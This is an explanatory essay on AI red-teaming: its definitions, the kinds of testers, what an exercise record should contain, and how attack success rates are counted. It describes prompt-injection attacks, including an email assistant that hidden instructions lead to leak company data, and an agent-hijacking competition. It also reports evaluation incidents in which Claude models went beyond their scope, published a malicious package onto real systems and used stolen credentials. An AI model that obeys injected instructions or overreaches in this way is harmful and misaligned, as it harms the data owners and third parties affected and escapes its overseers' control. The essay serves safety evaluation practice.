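# Documenting AI Red-Teaming, and Whether Internal or External Testers Should Do It

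## What AI red-teaming is and who carries it out

AI red-teaming is the deliberate search for ways an artificial intelligence system can fail, cause harm or be misused. Each exercise is bounded, with a stated target and aim, and is meant to help someone fix a flaw or decide how much it matters. Red-teamers might try to get discriminatory answers from a chatbot or trick an AI office assistant into revealing private data. They run exercises both before and after a system's public release. Developers often publish some of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, risks and safety tests.

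CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compares AI red-teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it fears cat burglars, or personnel files if it fears that someone could persuade an employee to open the door. If the team gets in, the bank has found a weakness. Otherwise, it has learned something about the attack it equipped the team to try, but very little about the other. In AI, the equivalent choice is the threat model, which describes the system, the weaknesses of interest, and the people and settings that might expose them. It determines what testers may attempt and which results count as harmful.

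### Benchmarks, audits and penetration tests

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines a benchmark as a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Every model gets the same questions, so the scores are comparable. Red-teamers adapt each attempt to the last answer, which makes their results somewhat less comparable but means they can find failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can be a first step towards automated, quantitative tests.

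*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which cites that description, also notes that automated attacks blur the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. CSET examined 18 commercial and open-source tools that can run tests directly against a model and found that most send prepared prompts through a fixed sequence of steps. Such a test is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming, even when the prompts are hostile, because it doesn't adapt to what the model does.

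An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. An auditor might check that a company ran the red-teaming exercise its own policy promised. Red-teamers instead look for what goes wrong, whether or not a rule covers it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite an older warning from the security literature that people who mistake red-teaming for an audit may share less about possible weaknesses. This is probably because staff who expect a pass-or-fail verdict have little reason to volunteer bad news.

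AI red-teaming is most similar to penetration testing. The computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *penetration testing* as assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. Its definition of a *red team* is broader: an authorised group that imitates a likely adversary against an organisation's defences and shows the defenders what works and what fails. AI red-teaming is broader still, because some of the failures it looks for involve no attacker. CSET gives the example of a chatbot that gives false legal advice to a user with no legal training and no ill intent, who acts on it and may be fined. Penetration testing would not cover this failure, because nobody has defeated a security feature.

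*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to counter groupthink in planning. AI developers and researchers took up the term widely after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Majumdar and his co-authors think part of the original practice has been lost, because military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas many AI companies test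 a product that already exists.

### Testing a model and testing a system

The testers' target, which may be a model or a system, matters as much as their methods. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system is everything a user or attacker encounters: the model, its interface, the data it can reach, the tools it can operate and any safeguards around it. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour, such as trained refusal, filters or monitoring. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, made the same distinction. It defined an AI model as a component of an information system, and an AI system as any software, hardware, tool or other utility that operates wholly or partly using AI.

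Some flaws exist only in the full system. CSET gives the example of a company assistant that can read, write and send email and has access to private company data. An outside attacker sends it a message containing hidden instructions. The assistant treats them as a legitimate request, looks up the company's finances or customer records, and emails them to the attacker. A tester with only the bare model could show that it obeys instructions buried in a document, but could not produce the leak, because the bare model has no mailbox and no confidential data to send. The remedy may therefore lie outside the model too, for instance in narrower access to data or a human check before messages leave the company.

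Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that parts that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. Finding that a model is safe or vulnerable therefore doesn't show that the same is true of a product built on it, and readers can't tell which a result applies to unless the report names what was tested.

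Practice has lagged behind this reasoning. Sinha and her co-authors draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams. All of the AI papers, and none of the cyber papers, described attacks on an AI component. The AI papers reported no attacks on the ordinary software around the model, although a real attacker will take whichever route is easiest. Sinha's group concludes that the two professions should merge. They reject the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. That view has some merit, and they concede that AI flaws often have no patch and that some of the harms are psychological or social. But the objection concerns how testers should work and what they should look for, and it doesn't address the risk to the mailbox in the example.

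Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta would widen the target further, to seven stages of a system's life from inception to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. These are good questions for an organisation to ask, but an exercise that includes all of them has no obvious end, and later readers of the results will struggle to tell what the team covered.

### The range of testers

The team that develops a system usually does some red-teaming itself. Many organisations also have a separate internal team that takes no part in building the product. Developers also contract outside experts for knowledge they lack in-house, in fields such as national security, medicine or law.

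Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are a newer group of testers. In the United States, CAISI, a centre within NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the federal government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release.

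Independent researchers, at universities or on their own, test systems without a commission from the developer. Crowds also test systems, usually for short periods. Some members are workers from online task platforms, while others attend a live event, such as the public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, or enter a competition for prize money. One crowdsourced exercise on an early Anthropic model produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks.

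Any of these parties can also automate the attacks, usually by instructing one language model to make another misbehave. Most published red-teaming now works this way. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. This count covers only public reports, and companies do much of their testing in private. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends using automated attackers for breadth and human ones for depth.

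An automated attacker is not independent of the organisation running it, because somebody has to tell it what to look for. To test how much those instructions matter, Feffer and Qian's team took five sets from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model turned each version into 100 attacks on each of five target models, 22,500 in all. The attacker and its method stayed the same, so the wording alone changed the results. Including examples was associated with higher success rates, while spelling out a definition of harm was associated with lower ones. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both did better than those in between. A company that automates its red-teaming therefore still brings its own staff's assumptions into the exercise through the prompt.

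NIST instead groups testers by what they know, not by who employs them. An appendix to its 2024 guidance on generative AI lists red-teaming exercises by the general public, by experts, by a combination of the two, and by people working with AI. In a combined exercise, for example, NIST suggests that experts could check or modify prompts written by members of the public. Expertise and employer are separate matters, since a virologist may work for the developer or for a university.

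The words "internal" and "external" describe who employs the tester. An internal tester works for the organisation that built or deployed the system, whether inside or outside the development team. An external tester works elsewhere, and may be paid by the developer, publicly funded or unpaid. External testers vary in their independence from the developer and their access to the system. For example, a biologist on a short contract who tests what the developer asks her to test, and may publish only with its consent, is external but close to the company in most other respects. An employee in a separate internal team could well have more say over what to test. A government institute has its own budget, but under a voluntary agreement it sees an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. A researcher with no contract is independent of the company, but can usually test only the product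 available to any customer.

Testers' access to the model also varies. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues examined for their 2024 survey, crowds worked under time limits through an ordinary programming interface, while selected experts had fewer limits on time and sometimes received versions of the model without its safeguards. Some of those expert teams included people from both inside and outside the company. The survey's questions for organisers therefore include how many internal and how many external members a team has, which allows for mixed teams. Testers' independence, meaning the degree to which they can choose methods, reach conclusions and publish without the developer's control, is a separate matter and cannot be determined from their job titles.

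### Two official definitions

US government bodies have disagreed about whether a developer's own staff can red-team. The 2023 executive order described AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled setting and "in collaboration with developers of AI". The word "often" means collaboration was normal but optional. Under the order, dedicated red teams would do most of the work, but it did not specify who should employ them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted at the time that this definition was broader than the usual security one, because it covered more than security and did not strictly require adversarial attacks.

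Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors thought the executive order's definition of red-teaming was too vague to build rules on. It left open which risks red-teaming can catch, who besides the developers should take part, and how anyone should document and report the results. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order after fifteen months, on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). By then NIST had put a close paraphrase of the definition into its guidance, and Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta still used much the same wording as a working definition later in 2025.

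The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a narrower view. In *AI Red Teaming*, two of its officials, Spring and Bawa, define the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They place it within testing, evaluation, verification and validation, a family of methods that software engineers have used for more than four decades. Under this definition, a developer's employees cannot red-team their own model, however thoroughly they test it. Spring and Bawa do not argue for the third-party condition. The body of their article argues for treating AI as software, and that argument would apply equally well to in-house testers.

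The condition also fits poorly with what the industry calls red-teaming. Developers conducted five of the six exercises in the 2024 survey, in some cases with outside experts on the team. CISA's wording would exclude the purely in-house exercises, and it is unclear whether it would exclude the mixed ones. The broader usage describes practice better, but it can mislead. When a company announces that its model has been red-teamed, a reader who has CISA's definition in mind will assume that outsiders did the work, and may be wrong. Readers can't tell from the word alone who the testers were, whether they attacked a model or a whole system, or what instructions they had. Anyone who commissions an exercise, or has to rely on one, must still ask what the testers must write down and who they should be.

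## What the record of an exercise should contain

The full record of a red-teaming exercise is everything the organisers keep from it, including logs, unsuccessful attempts, findings, fixes and retests. A finding is one observed failure, with the evidence for it and a judgment of its severity. The public report is any part of the record that the organisers publish, often in a system card. Most outsiders see only the public report, which can't include anything the testers didn't write down.

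In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on an exercise. The organisers in only three of the six cases they studied published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on experts. The survey therefore ends with a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. These questions are still a good outline for a record, although later work has exposed some gaps.

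### Before testing starts

The first entries in the question bank cover which version of the model the testers will attack, what extra training it has had, and whether the public already has it. Developers change their models often, including after release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) warns that a risk the testers found may be gone from an updated model, or may be larger than they judged. Unless the record gives the exact version, readers can't tell whether a result applies to the product they use, and the developer can't show that a fix changed anything. If the testers are attacking a whole system, the record should also include the developer's standing instructions to the model and the tools and data the model can access.

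The record should also list the safeguards in place during testing. OpenAI gives testers models at several stages, from early versions with no safeguards to the finished product. The early versions help the company learn what a model can do at its worst, but customers will never use them. Without the list, a reader who sees a harmful answer can't tell whether an ordinary user could get it too. A clean result could mean either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that a filter hid it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, add that a developer who reports only tests with safeguards switched on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

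The organisers should also write down the threat model and why they chose it over others. One question in the question bank is whether the exercise is meant to illustrate a few flaws, search for a wide range of them, or assess one specific risk. A team that set out to illustrate a few flaws has no basis for saying how common they are. The entry should describe the system's intended use (the tasks, users and settings its developers designed it for) and any edge conditions, which are unusual but possible inputs or settings at the limit of that design. Otherwise readers can't judge whether a failure would affect ordinary customers or only someone who went looking for it.

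Finally, the record should state what will count as success and how much risk the organisation will accept, both settled in advance. If the organisers choose the threshold afterwards, readers can't rule out that they fitted it to the result. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who announces that an external team found no "uplift" (extra help a model gives to someone attempting a harmful task) above the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To check the claim, a reader needs the test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, and the scope of the tests. According to Vishwarupe's team, developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold.

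Conventional cybersecurity teams settle many of these points in rules of engagement, which they agree with the host organisation before they start. Sinha and colleagues write that these rules include the scope, threat model, legal limits and expected reports. None of the AI papers in the review they draw on reported agreeing such rules beforehand. The record should include the agreed rules so that readers can tell which attacks the testers chose not to try and which the host had forbidden.

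### While the testers are at work

The question bank covers who is on the team, why the organisers chose them, what expertise they have and what they stand to gain. The answers matter most when a team finds nothing. A lack of findings about dangerous chemistry means little if nobody on the team could recognise a correct answer.

The record should also include the testers' instructions, word for word. In their 2026 simulations, Feffer and colleagues estimated that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They conclude that an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure sought, is "uninterpretable" without the instructions. This is right for rates and for comparisons between exercises, but a single documented failure is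 still a failure whatever instructions the testers had.

Feffer's team suggests that when instructions are too dangerous to release, organisers could describe them using 13 features of an exercise, such as the length of the instructions, the presence of examples, the definition of harm and the expertise of the participants. The full record can still include the original text.

The record should also describe the testers' access, time and tools. Testers may have used the same chat window as customers, or a programming interface through which they could send thousands of messages. Exercises in the 2026 review lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a real attacker would have had more opportunity than the testers did. Time limits also affect what people try. In one case in the 2024 survey, testers with limited time kept returning to the same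 kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A reader who knew only the number of successful attacks might assume the harder areas were safe.

### The test environment

The question bank has no entry for the test environment, meaning the computers, networks and accounts that a system can reach during the exercise. This omission matters more for an AI agent, which acts through software tools, than for a chatbot that only produces text. An agent can do real damage if its supposedly sealed environment is open to the outside.

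In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which several Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. These tests measured capability and were not red-teaming in the usual sense, but any exercise on an agent carries the same risk. An outside partner had built all the tests, which asked the model to retrieve secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems that were in scope. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

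Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Neither company knew of the problem until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, although the earliest incident dated from January. Anybody filling in a record before then would have written, in good faith, that the environment was isolated. A record should therefore state who checked the isolation, how and when, as well as the intended settings.

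In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation, state in each prompt what is in and out of scope, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. The record should include all of this. If it omits the solvability check, for example, a reader can't tell whether an agent that went out of scope had a legitimate way to finish the task.

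The incidents also show why organisers should keep complete transcripts. In July, Anthropic judged that the episodes were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Researchers could test this explanation because the transcripts had been saved. They showed the output of each step in the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. The researchers also restarted the run just before harmful actions and added a reminder of the task's scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

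By September, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis to biased reasoning and recklessness. It could not have done so from a summary, which would have preserved only the original explanation. Staff also found the fourth incident in the transcripts while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic's July search had missed it.

### Results, findings and learnings

After the exercise, the record should separate results, findings and learnings. Results are what the testers tried and how often it worked. Findings are the failures that someone judged important, and learnings are the resulting changes to the system's design, its tests or the organisation's policies.

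OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, shows the difference between results, findings and learnings. The results were the testers' conversations with the model and their outcomes. One finding was that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without anyone intending it. The learnings were the safeguards OpenAI then built and a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voice. A reader who had only the results would have to guess which failures were serious, while one who had only the findings would not know how hard the testers had to work for them or whether the company acted on them.

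OpenAI usually gives its external testers a set format for findings. Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements:

- the prompt and the model's output, or the whole conversation
- the category of the finding
- a risk level on a stated scale, such as low, medium or high
- notes on how the tester chose that level, with any context needed to understand the problem.

The notes are easy to skip, but they allow a later reader to disagree with the grade. After testing, staff decide which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, they consider writing one or changing how the model should behave. They also turn some of the testers' prompts into automated tests, as they did for the image generator DALL-E 3. Ahmad's team expects the format to grow as conversations get longer and models begin to operate other software. For an agent, the record would presumably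 need to include every action and its effect.

A form for findings has no obvious place for failed attempts, so the organisers need to log those separately. A system that testers broke in five of ten attempts is very different from one they broke in five of five thousand. Failed attempts also show which safeguards held and against which attacks. After an update, the developer can repeat them to check that they still fail.

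Untested areas need their own entry in the record. Readers can easily mistake silence about a risk for safety, but an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", as Feffer's team put it in 2026. The question bank covers possible blind spots in the team, but doesn't call for a list of untested areas. Organisers should write this list while they still remember whether they ruled an area out or ran out of time.

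The question bank covers how much time, computing power, money and expert help the exercise used. Without those figures, readers can't judge whether a better-funded attacker would probably get further. It also covers what the organisation will do about each risk, who is in charge of that work, how anyone will know whether it worked, and who will hold them to account. If no named person is responsible for a fix, readers can't assume that it went beyond a proposal.

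The record also needs the result of a retest, with the version number of the repaired system. Many AI flaws have no complete repair. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating such a flaw as a class of vulnerability and recording each specific way of exploiting it separately, as security specialists already do for ordinary software. A retest may then show that the developer has blocked one way of exploiting the flaw, but it does not prove that the whole class is gone.

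### An unusually full early release

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a published record can contain. The Anthropic team released 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers on language models of three sizes, each in four versions with different safety measures. The paper includes the instructions and the rates of pay. It also breaks the attacks down by model, which matters because one model received 17,739 of them, so pooled results would reflect that model far more than any other.

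The crowdworkers did not know which model they were attacking. Before each attack they briefly described their plan in writing, and afterwards they rated their own success from 0 to 4. On average they reported success about 35% of the time. To check these ratings, three reviewers each rated 1,000 of the conversations without a definition of harm.

Agreement was poor. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32 across the reviewers and the original attacker on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and reached at most 0.55 when they left out the attacker. The 35% figure therefore depends heavily on who was judging, which readers could not have known if Ganguli's team had published only the self-ratings.

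The paper also reports weaknesses in the data, so readers can allow for them. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a template for insults, changing a word or two each time. The pay helps explain this, since most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. The researchers saw no attacks involving computer code, although the models had been trained on it. Their own informal testing had also found a successful kind of attack that was missing from the dataset.

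The researchers surveyed the workers' backgrounds anonymously, so they could not link the answers to the attacks and can never learn whether people of different backgrounds found different harms. Anonymity may well have been the right choice, but organisers have to make such choices before testing begins.

### Reporting standards since 2025

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist for reporting on AI evaluations, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts. They wrote it for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and they treat red-teaming as a different method. Many of the checklist's fields would still apply to red-teaming, and several of those are missing from the question bank.

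Under STREAM, for example, a report should state what results would show that a model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability in question. It should also state what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. If people graded the answers, it should state how far the graders agreed. If a model graded them, it should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. This information would have been useful even for the 2022 dataset, whose instructions left "harmful" undefined.

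The record should also include how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and any notable disagreement about what they meant. A reader who doesn't know that staff had two days to study the results, or that one of the experts objected, will probably trust the conclusion too much.

Under STREAM, a report should also include a human baseline or explain why there isn't one. This may be the standard's most useful addition for red-teaming. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools such as web search. Without that comparison, a reader who learns that the model produced dangerous information can't tell whether it made anyone more able to cause harm.

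In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed and two co-authors compared STREAM with the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly to learn which fields developers would find hard to complete. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available.

Vishwarupe and colleagues start from the conclusions instead of the tests. They want NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, to require a "claim inventory" from anyone who submits a paper on the safety of a leading model. The inventory would list each safety claim with its scope, the material needed to check it, and any doubt caused by limited access or later changes to the model. An organisation could add such a list to the end of a red-teaming record with little work, and would quickly see which of its claims were untested.

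A formal international standard may follow. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives its scope as terminology, risks and methods for planning and carrying out red-teaming on AI systems. In January 2026, the testing company SGS listed the document as still under development in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*. A companion document on text-generating systems will include best practices for documentation, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*.

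### A completed record

Suppose an online shop has built an assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds of up to £100 without human approval. Before launch, four employees spend a week trying to get refunds that the shop doesn't owe. Their record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Assistant release 3.2, with the model version, standing instructions and refund software listed by number |
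| Safeguards | Trained refusal; filter on incoming messages; £100 limit on each refund |
| Intended use | Customers asking in English about orders from the past 90 days |
| Edge conditions | Partly refunded orders; shared accounts; messages in Spanish |
| Threat model | A customer with a genuine account and no technical skill who wants money the shop doesn't owe |
| Success criterion | Any refund that the written returns policy forbids; no launch if the team can repeat one |
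| Team | Two fraud specialists, one customer-service agent and one security engineer, none of whom built the assistant |
| Instructions | Full text attached; two examples of forbidden refunds |
| Access and tools | Ordinary chat window; no automated attacks |
| Environment | Copy of the shop with invented customers; security engineer confirmed each morning that no payment could leave it |
| Results | 240 conversations, 60 of each kind: false delivery claims, 0 forbidden refunds; false claims of staff approval, 0; threats and abuse, 0; second refund on the same order, 9 |
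| Untested | Spanish messages (no time); stolen accounts (out of scope) |
| Resources | 20 working days of staff time; £300 of computing |

The nine successes lead to one finding. On the third day, a fraud specialist asks for a £45 refund, receives it, and an hour later gets a second £45 for the same order. She saves the conversation and the refund software's log, and a colleague repeats the result. The log shows that the order page lists a refund only after the bank has processed it, which can take three days. Until then, the assistant may see an order with no refund. In the 51 failed attempts, the assistant found the earlier refund elsewhere in the customer's history or passed the request to staff.

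The team grades the finding as high severity because any customer could cause the failure, even by accident, and because the £100 limit applies to each refund but not to the whole order. The customer-service agent would have graded it medium, because the shop's monthly accounts check would catch the loss. The record includes her reasons alongside the team's grade.

The head of payments is responsible for the fix, which is due in two weeks. Until then, staff must approve any second refund. Her team changes the refund software so that it rejects a new request while an earlier one is pending, regardless of the assistant's output. An employee who had no part in this work then tests release 3.3. He repeats the 60 original conversations and adds 40 variations, and none produces a duplicate refund. He also runs 30 conversations in which the customer is owed a second, partial refund. The new rule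 wrongly blocks six of them, so he opens a new finding with its own owner.

The lessons go beyond this one flaw. The shop decides to enforce all limits on money in the refund software, where nothing said in a conversation can change them. It adds the 100 conversations to the tests it runs before every release, and rewrites its returns policy to cover partial refunds. Someone who reads the record a year later can see all this, and also that nobody has tested the assistant in Spanish.

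### Attackers don't follow checklists

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, has objected to detailed requirements for red-teaming. In comments to NIST on the 2023 executive order, CCIA argued that red-teaming may not suit "specific checklists or requirements" because attackers explore without a fixed structure. It asked instead for best practices, general principles and "process guideposts", so that companies wouldn't treat red-teaming as a formality.

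A form that lists harms could lead testers to look only for those harms. Ganguli's reviewers had 20 topic labels and still often needed "Other". In the 2026 simulations, success rates were lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). This suggests that too much guidance can hinder testers, although other differences between the sets of instructions may explain part of the gap.

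Testers can use a standard record and still choose how to attack. Ganguli's crowdworkers chose their own topics and had very open instructions, but the plan, transcript and rating for every attack were recorded in the same format. Cybersecurity teams likewise imitate real adversaries while working under agreed rules and reporting duties. Testers needn't do most of the paperwork, because the organisers can enter the version, safeguards and environment before anyone starts, and software can log the attempts.

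CCIA's other requests also depend on shared records. It wanted a clearer definition of red-teaming, so that everyone would apply the guidance consistently, and a centre for disclosing AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the public catalogue of software flaws. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which such a centre might have helped. Researchers reported a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that also had it. A disclosure centre could hardly match two reports of the same flaw if one omitted the model version and the other the safeguards.

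A form can be complete even if the exercise was poor. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Organisers can reduce the risk of box-ticking by leaving room for free text and not treating a full set of entries as a pass. A tester who finds a harm that fits none of the categories should be able to describe it in plain words and let somebody else classify it later.

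## How findings are graded and counted

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. One harmful answer shows that a flaw exists, but not how common it is. Repeating the successful prompt 20 times gives an estimate of how often that prompt works, though not of how often the whole system fails. If it works 19 times, an ordinary user who types something similar may well get the same result. If it works once, the flaw may matter only to someone willing to keep trying.

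A clean result proves less: as CSET notes, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does.

### The attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, and it depends heavily on what counts as a try. Suppose ten testers make 50 attempts each on a chatbot. Together they use 100 different prompts, five times each, covering ten types of attack, and 25 attempts succeed.

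| Unit | With at least one success | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| Prompts | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Attack types | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Testers | 3 | 10 | 30% |

All four rates are correct, so a company could truthfully publish any of them. The rate per attempt measures how often a single attack of this sort succeeds, while the rate per tester is closer to the chance that one determined person succeeds within 50 tries.

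The gap grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a true rate of 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 98% for 392.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova and colleagues, re-examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The researchers had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request for the new method, but had taken only one answer for the old. Chouldechova's team then put 160 requests to a model 50 times each, with no attack method, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request.

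The published rate also depends on which requests are in the test. Chouldechova's team looked at ten of the 160 requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable. A proper answer to an acceptable request still raises the published rate.

### A competition on 13 models

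In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, analyses the results. Participants tried to hijack AI agents through material the agents read while working, such as emails or web pages. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use software tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

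The competition lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants. The organisers replaced the models' names with random labels that differed for each participant, which made it hard to single out one company's product. After removing duplicates, they had 271,588 attempts. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt and chose 67,634 to submit for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded (3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions). Dziemian's team reports the rate per attempt, so a successful attempt counts as a failure if the participant didn't submit it.

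Every model failed at least once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate per attempt, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful share of attempts against the model | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Successful share of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

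The second row leaves out four pilot scenarios. For the third, the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks against all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer came last on this measure, because Alibaba's Qwen3 VL failed 53% of the time. The reruns also showed that successes differ in value, which a plain count ignores. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises this one-way pattern.

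Readers can have some confidence in large differences between the models, because the scenarios, rules and success criteria were largely the same for everyone, and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. Small differences, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), are less reliable. Three models couldn't process images, so they have no results for the computer-screen scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 16.2%. Without those scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have ranked last, but by a smaller margin.

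The rates don't predict how often attacks will succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organisers also asked developers to turn off extra filters. Each attack ran only once in the competition, and many failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Dziemian's team therefore treats the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

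Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models had the lowest rates. Because the models were randomly labeled, Anthropic's role probably did not affect how hard people attacked each one, although developers did advise on the design. Gray Swan has since repeated the event, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers have released newer models than those in the table.

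### What no successes in 300 attempts can show

Suppose a team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. A higher true rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

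The rule of three is a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound after *n* clean attempts at about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to put the upper bound at 1%.

A 1% bound on the failure rate is reassuring for mild harms but not for catastrophic ones. At that rate, a system that receives a million hostile requests could fail 10,000 times. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. This seems right, since even a perfect score on a test of feasible size would barely change estimates of the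 risk.

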